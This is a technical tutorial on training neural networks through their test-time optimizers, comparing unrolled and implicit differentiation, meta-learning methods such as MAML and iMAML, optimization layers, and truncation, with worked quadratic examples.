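# Training a network through its own test-time optimizer

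## What it means to train a network through its test-time optimizer

Most neural networks compute an answer in one pass through their layers. Some systems instead produce each answer by running an optimization algorithm, such as gradient descent. Engineers write the algorithm by hand, but a trained network supplies parts of the problem, such as the function to minimize or the starting point. Training a network through its test-time optimizer means sending gradients back through the algorithm's run, so that the network learns to make the algorithm produce good answers. Researchers have used the method for image restoration, robot planning and language modelling.

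*The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (Amos and Yarats, 2020) includes a small example in which the task is to predict a number y from a number x, where the right answer is x·sin(x). The network takes x and a candidate y and outputs a score, called an energy, rather than y itself. Lower energy should mean a better candidate. To make a prediction, the program starts from y = 0, takes ten steps of gradient descent on the energy with a step size of 0.1, and returns the tenth candidate. The training loss is the squared difference between that candidate and the right answer, with no target for the energies themselves. Training computes how a small change in each network weight would have moved the tenth candidate, then adjusts the weights to bring it closer to the right answer.

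The search for y is the *inner problem*, the optimization run at test time. The energy is the *inner objective*, the function the optimizer is written to lower. The inner objective forms a *landscape*, a surface over everything the optimizer can vary. Here the optimizer varies only one number, so the landscape for each x is a curve. The squared error of the tenth candidate is the *outer loss*, the training loss measured on what the inner problem returns. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 is a *fixed optimizer*, a hand-written update rule that training does not change.

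A *stop-gradient* is an instruction to treat a value as a constant in the backward pass, so that no gradient passes through it to earlier computations. If a programmer puts one on the ninth candidate, training can still improve the last step, from the ninth candidate to the tenth, but it ignores how the slope of the energy at the earlier candidates determined where the ninth one lay. Without the stop-gradient, training accounts for the network's effect on every step.

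### The two-level problem and its four families

Write z for whatever the optimizer varies, F for the inner objective, L for the outer loss and θ for everything that training learns. The general problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\hat z,\,y)\big]\qquad\text{where}\qquad \hat z=\mathrm{Opt}_K\big(F_\theta(\cdot\,;x),\,z_0\big)$$

Here Opt stands for the fixed optimizer, which runs for K steps from the starting point z₀. If it is gradient descent with step size η, each step is

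$$z_{k+1}=z_k-\eta\,\nabla_z F_\theta(z_k;x)$$

and ẑ is the last iterate. The learned quantities can enter through F, through z₀, or through both. In some systems further learned layers read ẑ before the outer loss is computed.

Few-shot learners learn z₀, the point where the optimizer starts. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) trained a network to learn a new task, such as recognizing a Segway, from one or a few pictures. In their method, MAML, the optimizer varies the network's own weights. The inner objective is the ordinary loss on those few pictures, and the optimizer takes one or a few gradient steps to lower it. The outer loss is the error of the updated network on other examples from the same task. Training therefore learns starting weights from which a few steps are enough to do the task well. Tandon, Dalal and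 colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, applied the same idea to language models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their model keeps training on next-token prediction while it reads a text, updating some of the layers in the last quarter of the network. The outer loss is the model's prediction error over the text as these updates are made.

The x·sin(x) example belongs to energy-based prediction, where the optimizer varies the answer and training learns the energy. The answer can be much larger than one number. In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017) cleaned up noisy Kinect depth images, with each gradient step changing every pixel of the candidate image. They also labelled the roles that phrases play in a sentence, such as who wants something and what is wanted. In their recommended design, a learned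 module supplies the first guess, so θ affects both the first guess and the energy.

Test-time-training layers are harder to picture. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, placed a small learner f inside the layers of a language model and used its weights W as the layer's memory. For each token x the layer forms two projections, θ_K x and θ_V x, and takes a gradient step on

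$$\ell(W;x)=\lVert f(\theta_K x;\,W)-\theta_V x\rVert^2$$

so that f gets better at predicting the second projection from the first. A third projection, θ_Q x, then goes into the updated f, and the result is the layer's output. Only W changes in the inner problem. The outer loss is the next-token error of the whole language model, and through it training learns the three projection matrices along with the rest of the network. Training therefore chooses the exercise on which the small learner practises. Tandon's group left that choice out: in their model the inner objective is next-token prediction itself.

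In differentiable solvers and planners, the optimizer adjusts a plan or some other solution. *Universal Planning Networks* (Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues, 2018) uses gradient descent to improve a sequence of robot actions. A learned encoder turns the current camera image and an image of the goal into vectors, a learned dynamics model predicts where the actions lead, and the inner objective is the distance between the predicted end state and the goal. The outer loss instead compares the planned actions with those of an expert. *Differentiable MPC for End-to-end Planning and Control* (Amos, Jimenez and colleagues, 2018) uses model predictive control (MPC), a standard engineering method that plans a whole trajectory to minimize a cost function, carries out the first action and then plans again. The paper learns the cost function and the dynamics from an imitation loss, and computes the gradient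 from conditions that hold at the solution rather than by backpropagating through the solver's steps. The approach is still in use. *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) describes a vehicle controller in which a network supplies the costs and targets for an MPC solver.

| Family | Optimizer varies (z) | Inner objective (F) | Training learns (θ) | Outer loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
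| Few-shot learners (MAML type) | Network weights | Loss on the data at hand | Starting weights | Loss of the updated network on further data |
| Energy-based prediction | The answer | Energy of the answer | The energy, sometimes the first guess | Error of the returned answer |
| Test-time-training layers | Weights of a small inner network | Error in predicting one projection of a token from another | The projections | Next-token error of the whole model |
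| Solvers and planners | A plan or other solution | Cost of the plan, or distance to the goal | Costs, dynamics or encoder | Difference from an expert's actions, or another task loss |

### Why not fit the parts separately

If a dynamics model is instead trained to predict the next state and only afterwards used for planning, the planner may choose bad actions because of the model's errors. It looks for actions with a low predicted cost, and a predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model is wrong. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) likened planning to an adversarial attack on the agent's own model. In its simulated chemical reactor, gradient-based planning produced abrupt valve movements and an imagined trajectory far from the real one. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra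 and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between predicted and real results in a maze task, where gradient descent lowered the planning loss inside the model without a matching decrease in the true distance to the goal. The cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many plans, keeps the best and samples again around them, had practically no gap in that test.

CEM is not always safe, though. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed CEM's plan after each iteration on a task with two rooms joined by a door. The success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. They found no such losses on the maze task, which fits the earlier result and suggests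 that the task matters as much as the planner.

When a network is trained through its optimizer, any model error that the optimizer exploits leads to a bad plan. The bad plan raises the outer loss, and training changes the model where the error did harm. This argument covers only the inputs and optimizer settings used in training. Srinivas and colleagues add that a model trained only for prediction may use its capacity on details that do not matter for the task. Amos and Yarats present their method as an answer to "objective mismatch", control researchers' term for training a model on one goal and using it for another.

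The clearest evidence that the mismatch hurts performance, even with no planner to exploit the model, comes from language modelling. In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed all attention layers from a Transformer, so that its only memory of earlier tokens was what test-time gradient steps stored in the weights. Under the same test-time procedure, starting weights trained in the ordinary way, without regard to the later updates, did only slightly better than a model with no memory, while starting weights trained through the updates did almost as well as full attention.

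Training through the optimizer is one remedy for exploitation, but there are others. Agrawal's group fine-tuned the world model on adversarially perturbed data, and gradient-based planning then matched or beat CEM in a tenth of the time. Tian's group left the world model unchanged and penalized plans whose actions disagreed with the predicted states, which raised the final success rate on the two-room task from 0.39 to 0.76. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) replaced the separate planner with a generative model that samples whole trajectories.

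### From Domke to MAML

Domke (2012) trained models through the optimizer in *Generic Methods for Optimization-Based Modeling* to reduce computation. Energy models were traditionally fitted by minimizing the energy almost exactly for every training example, then deriving the gradient from the minimum. Domke instead defined the prediction as the output of a set number of optimizer steps, converged or not, and worked out the backward pass for gradient descent and two faster related methods. Barbu (2009) had already trained an image-denoising model to run for a fixed number of steps, but by direct search over the parameters. Domke estimated that Barbu's four-step model took around 12 days to train, whereas his own ten-step model with the same number of filters took about 13 hours on a similar machine.

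The denoising scores were also good. Among the published results that Domke collected, a model with 24 filters, fitted separately and then minimized with 2,500 gradient steps, reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 27.75 (higher is better). Domke's own 24-filter model, trained through ten steps, reached 28.39. The two models differ in more than their training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Domke also noted that although he fixed the step size at 1, training still determined the effective step size, because scaling the energy scales every step.

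Five years later, Belanger and colleagues applied the method to energies computed by deep networks. Their previous training method was unreliable unless the inner search was accurate. *Unrolling* treats the optimizer's steps as layers of a network and backpropagates through all of them. It does not need an accurate search, because it improves whatever the search returns. On the depth images, they reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 40.4, against 36.3 for the best earlier system of this kind. They saw it as an advantage that unrolling tunes the energy to one particular minimization procedure. They decided against a learned optimizer because they thought it "diminishes the semantics of the energy".

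At the same 2017 conference, Finn and colleagues applied the idea to optimizing a network's weights instead of its answers. Earlier work on learning to learn had often trained a second model to produce the weight updates. Their method, MAML, used plain gradient descent and learned only the initial weights.

Both groups thus left the optimizer simple enough to read. The update rule takes a few lines of code, and anyone judging the system can check that it follows the slope of the displayed objective. But an optimizer can pass this check even when the objective doesn't rate the right answer best. Suppose the right answer for some input is 3, and training through ten steps of size 0.1 has produced the energy E(y) = −3y. The slope is −3 everywhere, so each step adds 0.3 and the tenth candidate, starting from 0, is exactly 3. The outer loss is zero, but the energy has no minimum and rates 4 as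 a better answer than 3. The optimizer did what its code says at every step, and it reached the right answer because training had fitted the slope to the number of steps. This leaves open what reading the optimizer tells you when everything it works on was trained through it.

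## Computing the gradient, and what each method rewards

Training the network requires the derivative of the returned answer with respect to the learned weights θ. Unrolling computes it by working backwards through the optimizer's steps. *Implicit differentiation* computes it from the conditions that hold at the inner solution, without using the steps that led there. The two methods can give different gradients on the same system and produce different learned energy functions.

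### Unrolling: credit for steering later steps

Let y_k be the candidate after k steps of gradient descent on an energy E_θ, and write α for the step size:

$$y_{k+1}=y_k-\alpha\,\nabla E_\theta(y_k)$$

A small change in θ affects y_{k+1} in two ways: it changes the slope at y_k, and it has already moved y_k itself. The mixed derivative M_k measures how much the slope at y_k changes as θ changes. The Hessian H_k measures how much the slope changes as y moves, so with a single variable it is just the curvature of the landscape. By the chain rule,

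$$\frac{dy_{k+1}}{d\theta}=(I-\alpha H_k)\,\frac{dy_k}{d\theta}-\alpha M_k$$

where I is the identity matrix. Applying the rule K times, beginning at the start y₀, gives

$$\frac{dy_K}{d\theta}=\Big[\prod_{j=0}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\Big]\frac{dy_0}{d\theta}\;-\;\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big[\prod_{j=k+1}^{K-1}(I-\alpha H_j)\Big]M_k$$

with later steps on the left in each product. K is the *horizon*, the number of inner steps that the optimizer runs before training measures the outer loss. Combining this derivative with the slope of the outer loss at y_K gives the gradient that training uses.

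The sum has one term for each step. At step k, a change in θ shifts the candidate by −αM_k, and the product carries that shift through all the later steps. In a bowl-shaped part of the landscape, the later steps shrink the shift because they pull every candidate towards the same minimum. Where the landscape curves downwards, they enlarge it. Because of the product, training can reward the network for a slope at step 2 that puts the candidate where steps 3 to 10 will carry it to the right answer. A stop-gradient on the second-to-last candidate would remove everything except −αM_{K−1}, the direct effect of the last step. The product can also make gradients vanish or explode in long unrolled runs, as they do in recurrent networks.

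The other term in the formula is the gradient through the starting point. It is zero if that point is constant, and it matters when a network supplies it. In MAML, this term is the whole derivative.

Software evaluates the formula from the last step to the first, starting with the vector v = ∇L(y_K). At each step it adds −αM_kᵀv to the gradient for θ and then replaces v with (I − αH_k)v. It only needs the product of the Hessian and a vector, so it never has to build the Hessian itself. Belanger and colleagues estimated that product from the difference between the energy's gradients at two nearby points. But the software needs every candidate along the path, so it must store them or recompute them.

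Forward mode avoids the storage by updating dy_k/dθ as the optimizer runs. But this matrix has a column for each learned weight, so the method is impractical for a large network. In reverse mode, differentiating one step takes three to four times as much computation as running it, according to *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026).

### Implicit differentiation: credit for moving the solution

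Now suppose that the optimizer runs until it reaches a *stationary point* y\*, where the gradient of the inner objective is zero and gradient descent would stay put. If θ changes a little, the stationary point moves to wherever the slope is zero again. Differentiating the condition ∇E_θ(y\*) = 0 with respect to θ gives

$$H\,\frac{dy^*}{d\theta}+M=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad\frac{dy^*}{d\theta}=-H^{-1}M$$

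with H and M taken at y\*. Neither the path nor the starting point appears in the result.

The formula is valid if the slope at y\* is exactly zero, the energy is twice continuously differentiable nearby, and H is invertible. The implicit function theorem then guarantees that the stationary point moves smoothly with θ. The same algebra works at a saddle or a peak, so the point need not be a minimum. If an energy has two equally deep valleys, a tiny change in θ can move the global minimum from one to the other. The global minimizer then has no derivative, although each valley's own minimum does. Amos and Yarats give this kind of problem as a reason for unrolling on non-convex energies, but warn that unrolling can overfit to the step count and step size.

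The straight-line energy E(y) = −3y from the previous section has no stationary point and its Hessian is zero, so implicit differentiation cannot be applied to it, but unrolling can.

On a smooth, strongly convex objective, the formulas for unrolling and implicit differentiation agree in the limit of many steps. Near the solution, H_k and M_k hardly change from step to step, so the unrolled sum approaches the geometric series −α(I + Φ + Φ² + …)M, with Φ = I − αH. If the spectral radius of Φ (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is below 1, this series converges to −H⁻¹M and the starting-point term vanishes. With a finite number of steps K, unrolling trains the weights to improve the iterate at step K, while implicit differentiation trains them to improve the solution itself.

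### A quadratic trained both ways

For example, suppose the energy is E(y) = ½(y − b)², whose minimum is at b, and b is the only trainable parameter. The optimizer starts at y = 0 and takes five steps of size 0.1. The target output is 1, and the outer loss is ½(ŷ − 1)², where ŷ is the output the optimizer returns.

The slope is y − b, so H = 1 and M = −1 everywhere. Each step closes a tenth of the distance to b, which leaves nine tenths of it:

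$$y_K=b+0.9^K(y_0-b),\qquad y_5=(1-0.9^5)\,b=0.40951\,b$$

The unrolled formula gives the same number from its five terms: 0.1 × (0.6561 + 0.729 + 0.81 + 0.9 + 1) = 0.40951. The first step contributes the smallest term because each of the four later steps multiplies its effect by 0.9. Unrolled training stops changing b when y₅ = 1, which happens at b = 1/0.40951 = 2.442. The optimizer's five steps then give 0.244, 0.464, 0.662, 0.840 and 1.

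The solution is b, so the implicit derivative is −1⁻¹ × (−1) = 1. Training on the solution therefore puts the minimum at the right answer, b = 1, but five steps towards it reach only 0.410.

Each result is correct for the computation its gradient describes. With b = 2.442, the system returns the right answer in five steps, although the optimum of its inner objective is 2.442 and the slope at the returned answer is −1.442. It would return 2.429 if run for 50 steps. With b = 1, the optimum of the objective is the right answer, but the system returns a poor answer after five steps and reaches 0.995 after 50. Someone who looked only at the inner objective would misjudge the five-step answer in both cases.

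Implicit differentiation gives b = 1 only if the solver converges during training. If a programmer stops it after five steps, measures the outer loss there and still applies the implicit formula, the gradient for b is (y₅ − 1) × 1. This is zero when y₅ = 1, so training goes back to b = 2.442. Changing the backward pass alone is therefore not enough to optimize the objective as written, because the outer loss must also be computed at a converged answer.

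### What a learned start can do

Now the objective is fixed at E(y) = ½y², which has its minimum at 0, and training can change only the starting point y₀. The wanted output is still 1. After K steps the candidate is 0.9^K · y₀, so a five-step system needs y₀ = 1/0.59049 = 1.694. Each step lowers the objective and moves the candidate from 1.694 towards 0, and the fifth step ends at 1, even though neither the objective nor the optimizer favours that value.

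| Horizon K | Learned minimum b, starting at 0 | Learned start y₀, minimum fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.111 |
| 5 | 2.442 | 1.694 |
| 10 | 1.535 | 2.868 |
| 20 | 1.138 | 8.225 |
| 50 | 1.005 | 194.0 |

As the horizon K grows, a learned minimum moves towards the right answer, while a learned start has to move further from it. At 50 steps the start would have to be near 194, and the start of 1.694 that worked for five steps would end at 0.009. The gradient for the start also shrinks, because moving y₀ by one unit moves the answer by 0.59 after five steps but only 0.005 after 50. A learned start can therefore override a fixed convex objective at short horizons, but becomes less able to as K grows.

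The number of steps doesn't reliably indicate how much the start still affects the answer, because the decay of that effect also depends on step size and curvature. Along a direction with curvature h, the effect shrinks by a factor of 1 − αh at each step. If h is 0.01 instead of 1, a start of 1.051 is enough to put the 50-step answer at 1. With many variables, an optimizer may settle quickly in some directions and hardly leave its start in others. If the objective has several minima, the start can also determine which one the optimizer reaches, even at a long horizon.

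Implicit differentiation gives the start no credit whatever, since the formula for the solution does not contain it. That would make it useless for MAML, which learns nothing else. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, solved the problem by writing the start into the inner objective. Their method, iMAML, adapts the network's weights φ to a task by minimizing

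$$\hat L(\phi)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\phi-\theta\rVert^2$$

where L̂ is the loss on the few examples at hand and θ is the learned start. The added term penalizes distance from θ, and λ sets its strength. At the solution φ = θ − ∇L̂(φ)/λ, and differentiating this gives

$$\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}=\Big(I+\frac1\lambda\nabla^2\hat L(\phi)\Big)^{-1}$$

For the quadratic with its minimum at 0 and λ = 2, the solution is two thirds of θ, so training would choose θ = 1.5 to get an answer of 1. The influence of θ no longer fades with more steps. It also no longer contradicts the displayed objective, which now includes the penalty and, with θ = 1.5, has its minimum at 1. MAML gets a similar effect from stopping early, which Rajeswaran and colleagues interpret as a form of regularization, but that effect depends on the step count, which is not part of the objective.

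### Memory and cost

| | Unrolling | Implicit differentiation |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient describes | The answer after K steps | The stationary point |
| Memory | Grows with K, unless the program recomputes the path | Does not grow with K |
| Backward work | One Hessian-vector product per step | One linear system at the solution |
| Optimizer | Must be differentiable at every step | Any solver that converges |
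| Gradient for the start | Yes, fading with K on a bowl | None, unless the objective contains the start |
| Trouble when | The path is long, or the product of factors vanishes or explodes | The solver has not converged, or H is singular or nearly so |

Inverting H exactly is infeasible for a neural network with thousands of weights or more. Instead, iMAML runs an inner optimizer until it is close to the solution, computes the slope v of the outer loss at that point, and approximately solves (I + ∇²L̂/λ)g = v for the gradient g. It uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative solver that needs only Hessian-vector products. Five iterations were enough in the experiments, and each takes about as much computation as differentiating one step in MAML.

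Rajeswaran's group compared the memory use of MAML and iMAML with a four-layer network on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. MAML's memory use grew in proportion to the number of inner steps and filled a 12-gigabyte graphics card at about 16 steps, while iMAML's did not grow. Larger cards now allow more steps, but MAML's memory use still grows in proportion to them. An unrolled system can also use less memory by taking more time. Belanger and colleagues kept only the energy network's inputs and outputs at each step and recomputed its internal values during the backward pass, so one copy of the network was enough.

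The accuracy results give little reason to prefer either method. With one example of each of 20 Omniglot characters, MAML classified 95.8% of new examples correctly and iMAML with gradient descent 94.5%. iMAML reached 96.2% with a stronger inner optimizer that included a line search, which chooses the step size and which unrolling can't differentiate through. First-order MAML, which drops the Hessian factors from the gradient, scored 89.4%. On Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, all five methods scored between 48% and 50%, and the margin of error for most of them was nearly two points. iMAML's advantages were that it used less memory and allowed a free choice of inner optimizer. It did not replace unrolling, which Tandon's group still used for language models in 2025.

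The paper also compares the accuracy of the gradients. On a linear regression problem with a known solution, both methods approached the exact gradient, meaning the gradient at the true solution, as the number of inner steps increased, and iMAML was closer at any finite number. But according to the paper's appendix, MAML's error is zero apart from rounding when measured against the answer that the K-step optimizer returns. The experiment therefore supports iMAML for systems that will run to convergence, but it doesn't show which method is better for a system that will always stop after five steps.

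The iMAML paper proves that the gradient's error is at most a constant times the solver's distance from the solution, plus the error left by the conjugate gradient method. The proof requires the combined inner objective to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least some amount μ in every direction. A large enough λ can ensure this. But the constant contains 1/μ², so if the objective is nearly flat in some direction, a small error in the solution can become a large error in the gradient. Belanger's group similarly reported that, in practice, implicit training of energy networks needed exact minimization and many conjugate gradient iterations to be reliable.

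The formulas also correct different parts of the energy. Unrolling has a term M_k for every candidate on the path, so one training example changes the energy all along the path from the start to the answer, whereas implicit differentiation changes it only near the solution. Belanger and colleagues considered this a drawback of the implicit method even where exact minimization is feasible, because it offers no way to speed up descent from a good first guess.

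### When the inner problem has constraints

Many planning and allocation problems limit the answer, for example with a budget or a maximum steering angle. The slope of the objective need not be zero at a constrained solution, because the limits can exclude the points where it is zero. Implicit differentiation then has to start from conditions that account for the limits as well as the slope.

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, worked this out for quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints:

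$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^\top Qz+q^\top z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Az=b,\ \ Gz\le h$$

Earlier layers of the network can supply any of these matrices and vectors. The solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which give each constraint a multiplier that measures how strongly it acts on the solution. The gradient of the objective and the gradients of the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, must sum to zero. The solution must also satisfy every constraint, and any inequality that is not at its limit must have a multiplier of zero. Differentiating these conditions gives a linear system for the changes in the solution and the multipliers.

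The backward pass adds almost no computation because it can reuse a matrix factorization from the solver. Amos and Kolter used an interior-point method, which at each iteration factorizes nearly the same matrix that is needed for the gradient. The factorization takes time proportional to the cube of the problem's size, while reusing it takes time proportional to the square. The cubic time of the forward pass still limits how large such a layer can be. In one test, the layer learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples of puzzles and solutions, without being given the rules.

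Constraints can also remove the gradient. If an answer is held at an upper limit of 1, a small change in the objective leaves it there, so the derivative is zero. When Belanger's group used unrolling, clipping each value to the range from 0 to 1 stopped the gradient wherever a step had gone outside that range. They avoided this by optimizing unrestricted numbers and converting them to probabilities afterwards. In OptNet, the KKT system becomes singular when an answer lies exactly on a limit but would be the same without it, because the solution has a kink there. Linear programs are even harder to differentiate because their solutions can jump from one corner of the allowed region to another, so researchers usually smooth the problem first.

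OptNet and similar layers required users to rewrite each problem by hand in a fixed standard form. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (2019) automated this for a broad class of convex problems. The user writes the objective and constraints in ordinary mathematical notation. The software checks that the problem is convex, translates it to the standard form, solves it and sends gradients back through the translation. The paper introduced a grammar for this called disciplined parametrized programming. Like older modelling languages, it builds expressions from functions of known curvature by rules that preserve convexity. *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers in Neural Architectures* (2024), a review, describes two changes to the older rules. Roughly, the checker narrows the use of parameters by treating them like variables instead of constants, but widens it by permitting a parameter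 to multiply a variable.

However, the layers accept only convex problems and pass every problem to one general type of solver. *Analyzing and Enhancing the Backward-Pass Convergence of Unrolled Optimization* (Kotary, Christopher and colleagues, 2023) found that this solver made non-negligible errors on a portfolio problem with a nonlinear risk limit. The paper's alternative, a library called fold-opt, lets any solver find the answer. Fold-opt then records a single differentiable update step at that answer and computes the implicit gradient from the step.

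They tested it on 15 non-convex problems in which a network predicted unknown costs and a commercial solver, Gurobi, then chose the decision. On all 15, training through the solver gave decisions with a much lower true cost than training the network to predict the costs accurately. The network trained for accurate prediction had the mismatch described in the previous section, even though these problems involved no dynamics model.

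### A converged answer with an unconverged gradient

An unrolled run can reach the solution well before its gradient matches the solution's gradient. Kotary and colleagues explained why by starting gradient descent exactly at the solution, so that the candidate never moves. The backward pass still has to repeat the update J ← ΦJ − αM, a simple iterative method for solving the implicit equation. The error in J shrinks at a rate set by the spectral radius of Φ. In the quadratic example, it falls by only a tenth per step.

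When the optimizer starts elsewhere, H_k and M_k keep changing until the candidate settles, which delays the gradient's convergence further. The group measured this on a problem that selects the most likely labels for an image. From random starts, the gradient always converged later than the answer, and step sizes that slowed convergence widened the gap. Polyak's rule, which adjusts the step size so that the answer is guaranteed to converge, failed most clearly. It lets the steps shrink towards zero, where they add almost nothing to the gradient, and the gradient's error levelled off about four orders of magnitude above the answer's. GMRES, a faster linear solver, solved the implicit equation in only a few iterations, even at step sizes for which the simple iteration diverges.

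The gradient can even get worse before it gets better. Scieur, Gidel and Bertrand (2022), in *The Curse of Unrolling*, showed on quadratic objectives that a large step size makes the derivative converge fast in the end, but possibly after a very long initial phase. A smaller step size avoids the initial phase and converges more slowly. Mehmood and colleagues extended the analysis to other smooth problems. If each step multiplies the distance to the solution by at most ρ < 1, they bound the derivative's error after k steps by

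$$\rho^k\,\dot e_0+k\,\rho^{k-1}\,\Gamma\,e_0$$

Here ė₀ is the initial error of the derivative, e₀ is the initial distance from the solution, and Γ reflects how much the optimizer's derivatives vary from place to place. The factor kρ^{k−1} rises before it falls, peaking near step 10 for ρ = 0.9 and near step 100 for ρ = 0.99. The formula is only an upper bound, so it shows why the derivative's error could rise but does not prove that it will.

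The quadratic example produces the effect if we change the energy to ½c(y − 1)², where c is the learned quantity. The minimum is at y = 1 for every positive c, so the solution's derivative with respect to c is zero. If the optimizer starts from y = 0 with c = 1, the derivative through K unrolled steps is 0.1 · K · 0.9^{K−1}, which is 0.1 after one step, 0.387 after ten and 0.029 after 50.

The value 0.387 is exactly right as the derivative of the tenth candidate, because a steeper bowl brings that candidate closer to 1 in the ten steps available, but it is wrong as an estimate of the solution's derivative. Mehmood and colleagues reduce this error by leaving early steps out of the backward pass or by starting each inner run from the previous solution. In this example, omitting the first five of the ten steps from the backward pass cuts the derivative to 0.194, which also halves the credit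 for making the optimizer faster.

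## Choosing how many steps to run and to differentiate

Researchers use *truncation* for three ways of reducing the compute or memory needed to train an unrolled system. A short horizon means running fewer inner steps before measuring the outer loss. Truncation in the strict sense means running all the steps but backpropagating through only some of them, usually the last few. A first-order approximation keeps every step in the backward pass but replaces each factor I − αH with I, which removes the need for the Hessian.

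Their effects differ even on the quadratic energy ½(y − b)², with steps of size 0.1 and a right answer of 1. Suppose training can adjust both the minimum b and the starting point y₀, each of which begins at 0, and the finished system will run 20 steps. Its answer is then

$$y_{20}=0.122\,y_0+0.878\,b$$

Many pairs of y₀ and b make this equal to 1. Gradient descent on the outer loss reaches a different pair depending on the training method, because each method splits the gradient differently between the start y₀ and the minimum b.

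| Training method | Credit to y₀ | Credit to b | Learned y₀ | Learned b | Answer after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling, 20 steps | 0.122 | 0.878 | 0.155 | 1.117 | 1 |
| Short horizon, 5 steps | 0.590 | 0.410 | 1.144 | 0.793 | 0.836 |
| Truncation, last 5 of 20 steps | 0 | 0.410 | 0 | 1.138 | 1 |
| First-order, 20 steps | 1 | 2 | 0.532 | 1.065 | 1 |

Only the short horizon gives a wrong answer at 20 steps, because it fitted the pair to a five-step run. Truncation assigns no credit to the start, because the backward pass stops before reaching it. The first-order gradient overstates the start's effect, because it ignores how later steps shrink that effect. Both still reach the right answer because this problem has a single example and can fit it exactly. A network must fit many examples with the same weights, so dividing credit wrongly also affects which errors remain after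 training.

First-order MAML computes the gradient as if all tasks were equally sensitive to the start. Suppose one task has curvature 1 and another 0.01. After 50 steps, moving the start by one unit moves the first answer by 0.005 and the second by 0.951, so the error on the first task contributes almost nothing to the true gradient. First-order MAML gives both errors full weight. Reptile, a related method, uses no outer gradient and moves the start part of the way towards the point the inner optimizer reached. If the minimum is fixed at 0, this rule pulls the start to 0, whatever the right answer is.

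For a learned energy, the mixed derivative M_k is also a second derivative. A first-order method has to keep it, because the energy can't be trained without it.

### Why short horizons favour small steps

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied what happens when gradient descent tunes a learning rate over a short run and the real run is much longer. They began with a problem that they could analyse exactly. The loss is a quadratic bowl in many dimensions. At each step the optimizer works with the correct curvature but a randomly displaced minimum, which imitates the noise of training on small batches of data. If the true minimum is at 0, the expected loss is

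$$\tfrac12\sum_i h_i\big(\mathbb{E}[w_i]^2+\mathrm{Var}[w_i]+\sigma_i^2\big)$$

where w_i is the weight in direction i, h_i is the curvature and σ_i² is the variance of the displaced minimum.

In directions of high curvature, the weight soon gets close to the minimum and then jumps around it, so most of the avoidable loss comes from the variance of these jumps. A smaller learning rate reduces the jumps and lowers the loss immediately. In directions of low curvature, the weight is still far from the minimum and needs many large steps to reach it. Over a few steps, the gain from reducing the jumps outweighs the lost progress in the flat directions, so a short horizon favours a small learning rate.

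In a test with 1,000 dimensions, Wu's group chose the learning rate and momentum at every step to minimize the loss one step ahead. The expected loss after 250 steps was 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best fixed values. A schedule optimized for the loss at step 250 reached 4.25. It kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps and then lowered it. The bias from looking only one step ahead requires both noise and unequal curvature. When the group removed the noise, looking one step ahead gave the best schedule.

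They then tuned the initial learning rate and its decay for a small network that classified handwritten digits, using horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The 100-step horizon produced a decay exponent more than a hundred times as large as the 20,000-step horizon did. At step 20,000, the training loss under the 100-step schedule was more than a thousand times as high as under the 20,000-step schedule, although the classification errors differed less. Horizons of 100 steps were typical of such work at the time, and they concluded that such horizons produce learning rates too small by multiple orders of magnitude. Removing the noise from the look-ahead by reusing one batch of data for all five steps didn't solve the problem, because the learning rates became so large that training was unstable.

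The bias could also affect a system with a fixed step size because, as Domke noted, training can still change the effective step size by scaling the energy. If the inner gradients are noisy, for instance from using only a few sampled examples, training with a short horizon could produce a landscape that is too flat for longer runs. This is an inference from the algebra, since Wu's group tuned only learning rates and momentum. With exact inner gradients, the landscape can instead become too steep. The quadratic trained for a single step needed its minimum at 10 to return 1, and a steeper bowl would also have helped it reach 1 in that step.

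Wu and colleagues say the problem does not affect few-shot learning, because a few-shot learner also takes only a few steps at test time. A training horizon does harm when it is shorter than the number of steps the system will run at test time. It is therefore safer to run all of those steps in training and save computation in the backward pass.

### Differentiating only the last steps

Truncation saves memory because the program stores only the candidates that the backward pass will visit. Shaban, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization*, worked out when the resulting error is small. Suppose the optimizer takes K gradient steps and the program differentiates the last n. Suppose also that the inner objective is smooth and curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, and that the step size α is no larger than one divided by the largest curvature.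 The error in the gradient is then at most

$$\frac{(1-\alpha\mu)^n}{\alpha\mu}\,C$$

where C is the size of the outer loss's slope times the largest direct effect of the learned quantities on any skipped step. The error shrinks exponentially as n grows. In a long run on the quadratic, the gradient for b is 59% too small if the program differentiates five steps, 12% too small with 20 and 0.5% too small with 50.

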